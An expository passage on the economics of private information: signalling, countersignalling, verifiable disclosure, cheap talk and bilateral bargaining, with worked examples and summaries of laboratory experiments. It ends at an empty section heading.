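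Now let a = 1/3, so that Ann always bets with a King and bets with a Jack one time in three. If she bets, Bob's probability that she has the King is 1 if he holds the Jack, 3/4 if he holds the Queen, and 0 if he holds the King. Ann doesn't know which of these beliefs he has. When she bluffs with a Jack, Bob is equally likely to hold the Queen or the King, and the bluff can work only against the Queen. In the same way, what Ann infers from a bet by Bob depends on her own card.

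How often the players bluff also depends on the stakes. If the ante is A and the bet B is less than 2A, Bob bluffs with a Jack with probability B/(2A + B), so he bluffs more when the bet is bigger. If B is less than A, Ann always bets with a King and sometimes bluffs. If B is between A and 2A, she never opens the betting. When B reaches 2A, both players can stop bluffing and the game is worth 0 to each.

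### Why equilibria multiply

Ann can use any of her many equilibrium strategies, because each is a best reply to Bob's strategy and loses 1/18 on average. When the players' interests partly coincide, it matters a great deal which equilibrium they are in.

Suppose two people are considering a joint venture. Each is reliable with probability 1/2 and knows only her own type. The venture is worth 10 to a person with a reliable partner and −20 to a person with an unreliable one, and it goes ahead only if both agree. Beforehand, they simultaneously choose whether to buy a certificate, which costs a reliable person 1 and an unreliable person 12.

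In one equilibrium, reliable people buy certificates and work only with others who have one. Each finds a partner half the time, so a reliable person expects 5 − 1 = 4. In another, nobody buys a certificate and the venture never happens, because an average partner is worth −5. The intuitive criterion does not remove this equilibrium. If one person did buy a certificate, the other would conclude that she was reliable, because no unreliable person would pay 12 to gain at most 10. But she would have learned nothing about him, so she would turn the venture down and lose the 1 she paid for the certificate.

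If everyone already knew that he was reliable, her certificate alone would bring her 10, and the equilibrium without certificates would fail the test. Refinements like the intuitive criterion restrict beliefs after an unexpected signal. Here those beliefs are already as favourable as possible, and the equilibrium persists because each person expects the other not to signal. The claimants' asymmetric equilibria depended on expectations in the same way.

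Refinements rule out more equilibria when several senders share the same secret. Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey (1991), in *Oligopoly Limit Pricing*, studied established firms that all know their industry's costs and a newcomer who sees only their prices. They used a refinement called unprejudiced beliefs, under which an observer who sees something unexpected assumes that as few senders as possible have departed from the equilibrium. If only one of two firms sets an unexpected price, the newcomer infers the costs from the other firm's price. A firm therefore cannot mislead the newcomer on its own, and the only separating equilibrium that survives has undistorted prices. Bester and Demuth reach a similar result for prices that show consumers the quality of a new entrant's product. Observers cannot check one rival's signal against another's in this way when each rival has its own secret.

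### Rivals with private costs

In 1989 George Mailath analysed two firms that set prices in two periods, each knowing only its own cost. A firm with higher costs charges more in the second period, and its rival, expecting this, charges more too. Each firm therefore raises its first-period price to make its costs seem higher. In a separating equilibrium neither firm is deceived, because each correctly infers the other's cost from its first-period price. But a firm that charged what it would have chosen without this incentive would seem to have lower costs than it really has, so both keep their first-period prices high.

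Sweeting, Tao and Yao, in *Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information*, extend Mailath's analysis to longer games. Let Π(θ, θ̂, p) be a firm's expected present and future profit when its cost is θ, its rival believes the cost is θ̂, and it charges p. By moving along the pricing rule p(θ), the firm in effect chooses which cost to imitate. It has no reason to imitate a slightly higher cost than its own if Π₂ + Π₃p′(θ) = 0, which gives

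p′(θ) = −Π₂/Π₃.

Here Π₂ is the gain from seeming to have slightly higher costs, and Π₃ is the effect of a slightly higher price on current profit. This effect is negative above the firm's ordinary price. The lowest-cost firm charges its ordinary price, which fixes the starting point. The single-crossing condition now requires higher-cost firms to be more willing to raise their prices to seem costlier.

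In one example, two firms' costs vary only between $8.00 and $8.05, and both would charge about $22.62 if they knew each other's costs. In the second-to-last period, a firm with a cost of $8.025 facing a rival that doesn't signal would charge $22.76. Charging this instead of its ordinary price loses it $0.00070 of profit per potential customer in that period but gains it $0.00079 in the last one, because at the ordinary price the rival would think the firm's cost was almost exactly $8.00 and would charge less in the last period. The rival has the same incentive, and when one firm's prices respond more strongly to its costs, the other gains more by signalling. In a long game, the average price reaches about $24.70 without any agreement between the firms, though this is still far below the $45.20 that would maximise their joint profit.

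If costs never changed, the first round of prices would reveal each firm's costs and signalling would stop. *Perpetual Signalling with Imperfectly Correlated Costs* (Mester, 1992) shows that signalling continues if costs change over time but depend on their past values, because each firm's knowledge of its rival's costs goes out of date. *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information* (Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka, 2015) considers firms whose costs stay constant over time and who see only a market price affected by random changes in demand. Given enough time, each firm learns its rivals' average cost, and play approaches what it would be if everyone knew the costs.

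Mester's firms choose quantities, which reverses the direction of the distortion. A firm that chooses how much to produce wants its rivals to produce less, so it overproduces to seem low-cost. Sweeting, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Output Signaling in Oligopoly*, find that the effects of signalling through quantities can remain large, or even grow, as the number of firms rises. By contrast, in one set of examples, signalling through prices raises them by 12% with two firms, but by only 1.5% with four and 0.5% with six.

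These games can also have several equilibria. Mailath proved that his two-period game with linear demand has only one. In longer games, Sweeting, Tao and Yao show that a firm has only one best separating reply to a given pricing rule of its rival, but more than one pair of rules may be best replies to each other. With two possible cost levels, a firm may have more than one best reply, so they always select the one that separates the types at the lowest cost to the firm. They still found several equilibria in some infinitely long games. When they widened the range of costs to between $8.00 and $8.15, signalling raised prices so far in long games that their conditions failed, and they could no longer compute a separating equilibrium.

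Sweeting and colleagues applied the model to the 2008 joint venture between the American brewers Miller and Coors, after which both the venture and its rival Anheuser-Busch raised prices. Earlier researchers had explained the increases by assuming collusion. Using data from before the venture, Sweeting and colleagues predicted similar increases without assuming any. They don't claim to have ruled out collusion, and a good fit to prices cannot show that the brewers meant to signal anything.

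### When the receiver has information of its own

A receiver may also have private evidence about the sender. Suppose employers give Spence's workers a test that 90% of able workers pass but only 10% of less able workers do. Nobody studies, and three-quarters of the workers are able. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the odds that a worker is able from 3:1 to 27:1, and a fail lowers them to 1:3. The wage is about 98.6 after a pass and 70 after a fail, so before taking the test an able worker expects 95.7 and a less able one 72.9.

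This pooling equilibrium now passes the intuitive criterion. An able worker would need about 1.36 years of study to show that she isn't one of the less able, which would leave her with at most 86.4. The test reduces her gain from separating, because employers already have some evidence of her ability. She would also have to study longer to separate, because a less able worker now has more to gain from imitating her. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) uses the same rule for combining two pieces of evidence to study a sender who commits to a signalling scheme. The sender has to plan for each action the receiver might take after every combination of her signal and his own.

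Without commitment, a receiver's private evidence can lead the best types not to signal. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this countersignalling. In their example, a job applicant can mention good school grades, and the interviewer will also hear from her former boss. Low, medium and high types are worth 400, 700 and 900, and low and high types are equally common. Mentioning good grades is free for medium and high types, but low types have poor grades and would have to lie. The boss recommends all high types, half of medium types and no low types.

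In one equilibrium, only medium types mention their grades. A medium type gets 700 by doing so. If she kept quiet, she would pass for a high type half the time and for a low type the other half, and get 650 on average. A high type gets 900 by keeping quiet, because she can count on her recommendation, and only 700 if she mentions her grades. Low types stay quiet as long as lying costs them at least 300. The equilibrium can also hold when recommendations are noisier. If a quarter of low types get good ones and a quarter of high types get bad ones, a high type still gets 712.5 by keeping quiet, more than the 700 she would get by mentioning her grades.

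Signalling costs satisfy single crossing in this model, but high types do not always send higher signals. When the receiver has no information of his own, all senders of a given signal expect the same response. Here he does have information, so a high type who keeps quiet expects a better response than a medium type who does the same, and she gains less by signalling. Raising the cost of a signal can therefore make high types use it. If mentioning grades cost medium types more than 50, they would stop, and high types could no longer distinguish themselves from medium types by keeping quiet.

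The standard signalling equilibrium still exists whenever types can choose from an unlimited range of signals, so countersignalling adds to the number of equilibria. Both kinds of equilibrium can satisfy the intuitive criterion and D1. Feltovich and colleagues prove that if the countersignalling equilibrium with the lowest signalling costs satisfies the intuitive criterion, every type does better in it than in any equilibrium with full separation. If there is a fourth, still higher type whose signalling costs are zero, there is also an equilibrium in which that type signals to distinguish itself from the high types, who don't signal.

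Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea in eight sessions, mostly with University of Pittsburgh undergraduates. In each round, 16 subjects drew roles as four high, eight medium and four low students, again worth 900, 700 and 400. Each chose a good or a bad grade. A good grade cost medium students 25 and low students 350, and gave high students a bonus of 25. Each student also had a test result, and a computer paid wages equal to the average value of the students with the same grade and result. In four sessions, half of each type passed the test, so it was uninformative. In the other four, all the high students, half the medium students and none of the low students passed. The table shows how often students chose good grades in rounds 10 to 12.

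| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative test, predicted | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Uninformative test, observed | 95% | 95% | 23% |
| Informative test, predicted | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Informative test, observed | 56% | 75% | 4% |

In the first three rounds, high students chose good grades 98% of the time in both conditions. With the informative test, this had fallen to 44% by round 12, even though choosing a bad grade meant giving up a bonus. But medium students also chose good grades less often in this condition, and the difference between high and medium students was not statistically significant when each session counted as one observation. High students had a reason to change slowly, because while the other high students kept choosing good grades, a high student gained from a bad one only if at least seven of the eight medium students chose good grades, which happened in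 18 of 48 rounds. The experiment shows that some senders learn to countersignal, but because a computer set the wages, it does not test whether human employers would recognise it.

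## Will privately informed players tell each other the truth before they play?

Spence's workers and Mailath's firms revealed what they knew through costly actions. Players can also talk before they play. For example, firms publish their costs, and negotiators describe how badly they need a deal. How much the listener learns from such statements depends largely on whether the listener can check them. The listener cannot check cheap talk, such as the reports of a prosecutor without commitment. Under verifiable disclosure, a player can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

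### Why silence gives a player away

Suppose a seller knows the quality of her goods, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and can prove it for free. Buyers pay the quality they expect. If no seller proved anything, buyers would pay 3, so sellers of quality 4 and 5 would gain by proving theirs. The silent sellers would then have an average quality of 2, so sellers of quality 3 would come forward too. That would lower the silent average to 1.5, which would bring out quality 2. Only the worst seller has nothing to gain from proof, so buyers take silence to mean quality 1. Economists call this argument unravelling. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of verifiable disclosure to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

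The seller wants a better price, but a player about to compete with her listener cares about how the listener will play. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) studies games in which privately informed players can make certifiable statements before they play, and gives sufficient conditions for all the private information to be revealed.

A market with two firms shows how this works. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. A firm's cost per unit is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability, and only the firm itself knows which. If firm i expects its rival to produce e, it does best to produce (1 − c_i − e)/2, where c_i is its cost. If both costs are public, solving the two equations gives an output of (1 − 2c_i + c_j)/3. If they are not, let m_i be the cost that the rival expects firm i to have. Firm i then produces

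q_i = (2 − 3c_i + 2m_j − m_i)/6,

and its profit is the square of this. Since m_i has a minus sign, a firm gains from seeming cheaper, whatever its own cost and whatever its rival has disclosed. A rival that expects a low-cost competitor expects it to produce a lot, and produces less itself.

| Expected profit | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm discloses | 0.106 | 0.031 |
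| Only this firm discloses | 0.123 | 0.023 |
| Both firms disclose | 0.125 | 0.025 |

A low-cost firm therefore proves that its cost is low. Once low-cost firms do this, silence means a high cost, so a high-cost firm gains nothing by keeping quiet. It would prefer that nobody disclosed, but it can't stop low-cost firms from doing so. Averaged over both types, a firm earns 0.075 when everyone discloses and 0.068 when nobody does, so before learning their costs both firms would welcome a rule requiring disclosure. If the firms set prices instead, each would want to seem to have a high cost, as Mailath's firms did. High-cost firms would then prove their costs, and silence would suggest a low cost.

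*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) characterises the games that have a fully revealing equilibrium in which players attribute any deviation to a single type, just as the rival in the duopoly takes silence to mean high cost. For one class of games, it shows that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the available evidence is rich enough. In the duopoly, low-cost firms need proof of their cost but high-cost firms do not, because no firm wants to be mistaken for a high-cost one.

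Attributing silence to one type does not always prevent it. Suppose type A wants to pass for B, B for C, and C for A. If the listener takes silence to mean A, C keeps quiet. If she takes it to mean B, A keeps quiet, and if she takes it to mean C, B does.

Unravelling is also incomplete when proof is expensive. If proof costs the seller 1.2, a seller of quality 2 never buys it, because she would keep only 0.8 and even the worst goods sell for 1. In one equilibrium the two lowest qualities stay silent and sell for 1.5. In another, the three lowest stay silent and sell for 2. Emons and Fluet, in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, study interested parties who pay to report facts to a decision-maker, and find that in typical cases the parties never reveal everything. The decision-maker may do better by barring one party from reporting, or by allowing cheap talk so that the parties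 can settle on a particular equilibrium.

Silence is also ambiguous if some sellers have no proof to show. Suppose half the sellers at each quality level have none. Sellers who can prove a quality of 1 or 2 then stay silent too, and buyers pay about 2.57 for goods of unproven quality. Sellers who can prove a quality of 3 or more still do so.

### What unchecked words can convey

If the firms in the duopoly could only make unsupported claims, high-cost and low-cost firms would both claim a low cost, and neither firm would learn anything about its rival. Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium like this, called a babbling equilibrium, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. The listener ignores all messages, so the speaker has no reason to base them on what she knows, and if she doesn't, the listener is right to ignore them.

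In a zero-sum game, cheap talk changes nobody's average payoff. Let v be the most a listener can earn on average if he knows only the prior. He can always earn v by ignoring what he hears. But the speaker can babble, choosing her message without regard to the facts, and his response then has no connection with the truth and earns him at most v. He therefore gets exactly v in every equilibrium. Ann's bets in three-card poker did convey information in a zero-sum game, but a bet, unlike a cheap message, changes the stakes. The proof also needs payoffs that sum to zero and, as Wolitzky points out, does not extend to players who merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

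*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cases where the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. In its best-known example, an adviser knows a number t, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener chooses an action a and wants it to equal t. The adviser wants it to equal t + b, where b is his bias. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between a and the action that person wants. If b = 1/20 and the listener believed every report, an adviser who saw 0.50 would report 0.55, so complete honesty is not an equilibrium.

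What the adviser can do is say which of several intervals contains t. The listener then chooses the middle of that interval. If t falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between naming one and the other, so his ideal action t + b must lie halfway between their midpoints. Writing t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on for the boundaries, this gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) + 4b.

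Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, which is 0.2 here. Three intervals of length x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 add up to 1 if x = 2/15, so the boundaries are 2/15 and 7/15 and the listener's three actions are 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15. An adviser who sees exactly 2/15 wants 11/60, which is 7/60 away from both 1/15 and 3/10. Four intervals would not fit, because their lengths would add up to more than 1.2. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two intervals do not fit, so the only equilibrium is babbling.

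The adviser is vaguer about high numbers because those are the ones he is tempted to report. Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium has this interval form. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in Sobel and Crawford's proof that such equilibria exist, and gave a correct proof.

The listener's average loss is 0.083 without advice and 0.016 with three intervals. The adviser's average loss is higher by b², or 0.0025, in each equilibrium, so both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. If the adviser could commit to telling the whole truth, his loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025.

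Equilibria with one or two intervals also exist, but there is a reason to doubt them: they fail a test that Wolitzky describes, due to Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel. An equilibrium passes if an adviser who saw 0 would not want to reveal it even if he could. This adviser wants an action of 0.05. He gets 0.5 with one interval, where he babbles, and 0.2 with two, so he would rather reveal the truth and get 0. With three intervals, the most informative equilibrium, he gets 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so only this equilibrium passes.

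A speaker who always wants the same thing can sometimes be informative too. Wolitzky gives an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller knows the values of the goods, and the buyer knows the value of buying nothing. The seller can't credibly praise both goods, but she can credibly say which is better because she doesn't care which one she sells. Doing so raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

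### When the listener has evidence of her own

The buyer's secret in that example is unrelated to the quality of the goods. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) shows that an adviser may stop conveying any information when the listener has private evidence about the subject of his report, even though she could use that evidence to catch him lying.

In her example the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser's bias is 1/3. A listener without evidence learns whether the state is 0 or higher, and if it is higher she chooses 3/4. An adviser who sees 0 wants her to choose 1/3, and he tells the truth because 0 is closer to 1/3 than 3/4 is.

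Now suppose the listener also has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and otherwise one step off. When the adviser sees 0, her signal is probably 0 too. If he says "high" and she trusts him, she concludes that the state must be 1/2, the lowest value consistent with both his message and her signal, and chooses 1/2. With probability 0.3 her signal is 1/2 and she chooses 0.65. His average loss is 0.050 if he lies and 0.111 if he tells the truth, so he lies. His messages therefore can't be informative, and the listener has to rely on her signal. Her average loss rises from 0.042 without the signal to 0.071 with it, and the adviser's rises by the same amount.

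The listener's own signal makes exaggeration safer for the adviser, because it pulls her action back towards the truth. Moreno de Barreda calls this the information effect. There is also a risk effect, because the adviser dislikes not knowing exactly how the listener will respond. She relies most on her signal when his message is vague, so the risk effect makes vague messages less attractive to him. With squared losses, the information effect is stronger. For any signal of the kind Moreno de Barreda studies, communication breaks down completely at some biases below 1/4, and for any bias, a precise enough signal ends communication.

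A weaker signal reduces communication but does not end it. If the adviser again has a bias of 1/20 and the listener's signal has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the boundaries move down from 0.133 and 0.467 to 0.086 and 0.39, so his message for high numbers covers a wider range. The listener's loss rises by only 2%, from 0.0159 to 0.0162, but she would still do better with no signal. She gains from a signal only if the standard deviation of its error is below about 0.17. To avoid the loss, she would have to commit to not looking at the signal, which is difficult because she always wants to look once the adviser has spoken. The result depends on how much the adviser dislikes risk. If his loss is the sixth power of the distance instead of the square, a signal can make him slightly more informative at a bias of 1/4.

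Whether the adviser tells the truth also depends on how the listener's own signal errs. In Ishida and Shimizu (2012), *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, her signal is exactly right with probability q and otherwise pure noise, and she can't tell which. If it falls in the interval the adviser names, she gives it weight. If it falls outside, she concludes that it was noise and ignores it. So when the adviser lies, she discards the evidence that would have weakened her response and follows the lie in full.

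Suppose the bias is 1/4, at which an uninformed listener learns nothing, and let q be 1/2. The adviser can now credibly say whether t is below 0.02. If t is just below 0.02, his loss is 0.065 if he tells the truth and 0.068 if he lies. If t is just above, the losses are 0.039 and 0.068. He conveys very little information here, but Ishida and Shimizu prove that for every q above 0, all the equilibria of the original model remain and there are also better ones. When a signal seems to contradict the message, the listener in Moreno de Barreda's model can still use it to decide which end of the interval to favour, whereas in Ishida and Shimizu's model she learns nothing from it.

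An adviser may also tell a listener who has her own evidence only whether the state is extreme or moderate. Chen (2009), in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, finds equilibria of this kind when the listener's signal is either high or low. The adviser doesn't need to say which extreme, because he expects her signal to indicate it. An adviser who sees a middling state can't predict her signal and prefers the message that leads to moderate actions.

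Chen shows that, under mild conditions, a decision-maker can't truthfully tell her adviser what she knows before he advises her. If the adviser thinks her signal was high, he expects her to choose higher actions within any interval. This suits an adviser with an upward bias, so he exaggerates less and his intervals become more even. She therefore wants him to think her signal was high, whatever it was, and he has no reason to believe her. Chen sees this as an argument for letting information flow upwards in an organisation, since a manager learns little more by sharing her own opinion first. The obstacle is specific to Chen's setting, where both signals concern the same state. *Two-sided strategic information transmission* (Chiba and Hori, 2022) analyses independent signals that jointly determine the ideal action, and finds that a decision-maker who speaks first uses a strategy that does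 not simply sort her signals from low to high.

### When both sides talk and both sides act

In all these models only the listener acts. When both players have secrets and both must act, talk can also help them coordinate. When a buyer and a seller bargain, talk can make more outcomes possible. In an arms-race model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, talk cuts the probability of a race from 1 to nearly 0, even though the players can't reveal everything.

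Ganguly and Ray (2023), in *Information revelation and coordination using cheap talk*, found a case in which both players tell the whole truth. Two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. Each person gets 1 if both go to that person's favourite and 0 if they go to different places. If both go to the other's favourite, an easy-going person gets H and a keen one gets a smaller amount, L. Each is easy-going with probability p and knows only their own type. Both announce a type simultaneously before choosing where to go.

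In the truthful equilibrium, if one is keen and the other easy-going, they go to the keen one's favourite. If both announce the same type, each randomises so that the other is indifferent, and they miss each other about half the time. Take H = 0.9, L = 0.65 and p = 0.4, which experimenters later used. An easy-going person who claims to be keen gains 0.53 if the other is easy-going, because they then go to the liar's favourite, but loses 0.35 if the other is keen, because both have then claimed to be keen and they randomise. Weighted by the probabilities, the gain is 0.211 and the loss 0.213, so honesty is slightly better. Weighted the same way, a keen person who claims to be easy-going gains 0.15 by avoiding a clash with another keen person but loses 0.21 when the other is easy-going, so honesty is better for them too.

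Ganguly and Ray prove that the equilibrium exists only if p lies between

(L² + L²H)/(1 + L + L² + L²H) and (LH + LH²)/(1 + L + LH + LH²),

which are 0.327 and 0.4025 here. If easy-going people are more common than that, they start to pose as keen, and if they are rarer, keen people pose as easy-going. For p between about 0.64 and 0.71, there is an equilibrium in which easy-going people tell the truth 63% of the time and keen people always do.

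Truth-telling depends on both players speaking at once. If only one speaks, an easy-going speaker can claim to be keen and get 1 instead of 0.9, with no risk of a clash. If they speak in turn and the first admits to being easy-going, the second will always claim to be keen. Ganguly and Ray show that neither arrangement has an equilibrium in which players speak truthfully and then act on what they have heard.

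On average each person gets 0.67 in the truthful equilibrium, compared with 0.456 when they can't talk. They could do better by revealing nothing. Each could send one of two meaningless messages with equal probability, and they could go to the opera if the messages match and to the football if they don't. Neither can change the odds alone, so the choice is a fair coin toss. They always go to the same event, and each gets 0.875 on average. Ganguly and Ray set this equilibrium aside because it conveys no information and requires the two to treat the same pair of messages differently.

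### Honesty in the laboratory

In *Transparency is Overrated* (2017), Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues had students play this game for 20 rounds with changing partners, at £1 a point. The main experiment had 144 students at the University of York. In one group players could not talk, in another both players announced a type, and in a third only one did. The payoffs for easy-going and keen players were as above, and the computer drew a new type for each player every round.

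| | No talk | Both talk | One talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players coordinate, predicted if all are honest | 48% | 73% | 100% |
| Players coordinate, observed | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| Honest announcements | – | 78% | 81% |

When both players talked, those who had been truthful mostly then played as the equilibrium predicts. When only one talked, announcements should in theory either carry no information or have no effect, but players were honest and their partners acted on what they heard. Payoffs were highest when only one talked, although the difference from the group in which both talked was only weakly significant across all 20 rounds and became clearer in the last ten.

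The honesty of lone speakers is less impressive than it looks. An easy-going speaker whose partner followed the announcement gave up only 10p by telling the truth. Keen speakers had no reason to lie, yet they misreported 18% of the time, almost as often as easy-going speakers (21%). Types also changed from round to round, so a player who gave way in one round might benefit in the next. Cabrales and colleagues suspect that honesty would not last if the same people always lost out. In a smaller experiment at University College London, 72 students wrote out complete plans in advance, and only 59% of plans were honest when both players talked and 54% when one talked.

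In *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021) tested whether charging for messages makes them more useful, as Spence's argument implies. Two hundred subjects in Düsseldorf played 15 rounds with changing partners. In each round both players chose High or Low. A player who chose Low got 24 if the partner chose High and 20 otherwise. A player who chose High got 10 if the partner chose Low. If both chose High, a "cooperator" got 50 and a "defector" got 22, so defectors always did better with Low. Each player was equally likely to be either type, and only the player knew which. In two of the three treatments, each player could first promise to choose High, for free in one and for a fee of 3 in the other, and could then break the promise without further penalty.

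Free promises should not help cooperators, since defectors would make them too, hoping to get 24. The best equilibrium gives a cooperator (50 + 10)/2 = 30, the same as without messages. With the fee of 3, a defector who promised would get (24 + 20)/2 − 3 = 19, less than the 20 he can be sure of, so only cooperators pay. They then choose High only with a partner who has also paid, and get (50 + 20)/2 − 3 = 32.

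| | No messages | Free messages | Messages cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' payoff, best equilibrium | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Cooperators' payoff, observed | 21.7 | 30.8 | 26.8 |
| Cooperators who promised | – | 82% | 49% |
| Defectors who promised | – | 43% | 4% |

The fee deterred defectors from making promises, but it also deterred half of the cooperators. Free promises worked better because more than half of the defectors declined to make a promise they would break. When two cooperators met, both chose High 81% of the time with free promises and 63% of the time with a fee.

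Kirchsteiger and colleagues account for this by supposing that half of all people keep any promise they make. Their model then has equilibria in which cooperators earn 31.25 with free messages and 27 with costly ones, close to the observed payoffs. They chose one half after seeing how the defectors behaved, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. A better test is how cooperators act when they have promised and their partner has not. The model predicts that they choose High more often if the promise cost money, and they did, 74% of the time against 45% when it was free. A promise also differs from the reports about a ball's colour in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, because the speaker can still make a promise true.

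## What do secrets on both sides cost a buyer and a seller?

A buyer and a seller both gain from trading at any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. But the buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one, so each wants to seem reluctant to trade. If both exaggerate their reluctance, they may fail to trade even though some price would have suited them both.

### Sealed offers

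Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a double auction, in which the buyer and the seller submit sealed offers at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade. Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent, each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own figure.

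Suppose also that the seller's asks are spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask L. A bid of b then succeeds with a probability proportional to b − L. The asks it beats average (b + L)/2, so the average price is (3b + L)/4, and the buyer chooses b to maximise

(b − L)(v − (3b + L)/4).

The best bid for a buyer with value v is 2v/3 + L/3, where L is the lowest ask. By the same reasoning, a seller with cost c who faces bids spread evenly up to a highest bid H asks 2c/3 + H/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller whose cost is 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer whose value is 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. These equations give L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, so the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. Both offers are spread evenly, as each side assumed, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

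A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.483. If he bid the full 0.6, his chance of trading would rise from 0.35 to 0.525, but his average gain from a trade would fall by half, from 0.175 to 0.0875.

The bid reaches the ask only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The buyer and seller therefore trade with probability 9/32, although both would gain from trade with probability 1/2. The trades they miss are the least valuable ones, so they lose a smaller share of the gains than of the trades. Their expected gains are 9/64 (0.141), or 84% of the possible 1/6 (0.167).

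Each offer understates how much its maker wants to trade, but it deceives nobody. The bid rises by two-thirds of any increase in the buyer's value, so a seller who knows his strategy can work out that his value is 1.5 times his bid, minus 1/8. This is separating behaviour, since buyers with different values bid differently if they have any chance of trading. The seller can't exploit this, because she sees the bid only after fixing her ask. But the rule works only if both sides accept a failure to trade as final. A buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 submit 0.483 and 0.517 and don't trade, although both can work out from the opened offers that they could have shared a gain of 0.2. If they expected a second chance, each would want to exaggerate more in the first round.

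The double auction also has many other equilibria. In one, all buyers with values above 1/2 bid 1/2 and all sellers with costs below 1/2 ask 1/2, which gives expected gains of 1/8. In another, buyers always bid 0 and sellers always ask 1, so nobody trades. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, whose efficiency ranges from the best achievable down to zero.

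In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured much of the possible gain, and their offers broadly resembled those of the linear equilibrium. They need not have reasoned their way to an equilibrium, because cruder reasoning can produce similar offers, as Possajennikov and Saran (2018) point out in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*. A buyer who thinks that asks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 bids 2v/3. A buyer who thinks that sellers reason in this crude way expects no ask below 1/3 and bids 2v/3 + 1/9. If a quarter of buyers reason the first way and the rest the second, the average bid is exactly the linear equilibrium bid, 2v/3 + 1/12.

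### Why no other rules can fix it

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the problem is not specific to the double auction. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Then no bargaining rules lead to trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost, unless an outsider subsidises the traders or someone has to take part at an expected loss.

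The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible set of rules. Any equilibrium of any bargaining game can be reproduced by a broker who privately asks each side for its true figure and then plays that side's equilibrium strategy for it. Neither side gains by lying to the broker, because a lie would only make him play a different strategy for that side, and its equilibrium strategy was already a best reply. So the proof only needs to consider brokers to whom both sides tell the truth.

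Truth has a price. Let P(v) be the probability that a buyer with value v ends up trading. If he behaves like a buyer whose value is lower by a small amount ε, he gets what that buyer gets, plus an extra ε whenever he trades. To keep him honest, the rules must give him at least this much, so his expected payoff has to rise with his value at the rate P(v):

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ P(t) dt.

If trade happened whenever the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v, the share of sellers with lower costs. His expected payoff would have to be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers would also need at least 1/6 on average, for the same reason. Together they would need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so the outsider would have to add at least 1/6.

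The gains from trade can cover the payments for honesty if the traders give up the least valuable trades. This lowers P(v), which reduces the payment that every buyer with a higher value can demand. If they trade only when the gap between value and cost is at least 0.2, the gains are 0.149 and the payments for honesty are 0.171. With a gap of 1/4, both are exactly 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules can do better, so the linear equilibrium of the double auction is as efficient as bargaining can be in the uniform case. A broker who set the rules to maximize his own profit would allow trade only when the gap is at least 1/2.

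The impossibility result depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal probability. The two can trade at 2 whenever both are willing, and they never miss a worthwhile trade. But spreading even a small probability over all the costs from 1 to 4 and all the values from 0 to 3 makes this impossible. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that what a person will pay doesn't depend on how rich he is. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and lets people value the good more as they get richer. Efficient trade is then possible if private information does not affect preferences too strongly.

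Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that, in the worst case, the best trading rules secure exactly half of the possible gains. Until recently, theorists knew only that this share was between 31.7% and 73.6%. The cases that come close to half have some probability concentrated on the seller's lowest possible cost and the buyer's highest possible value.

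### Can talk before bidding help?

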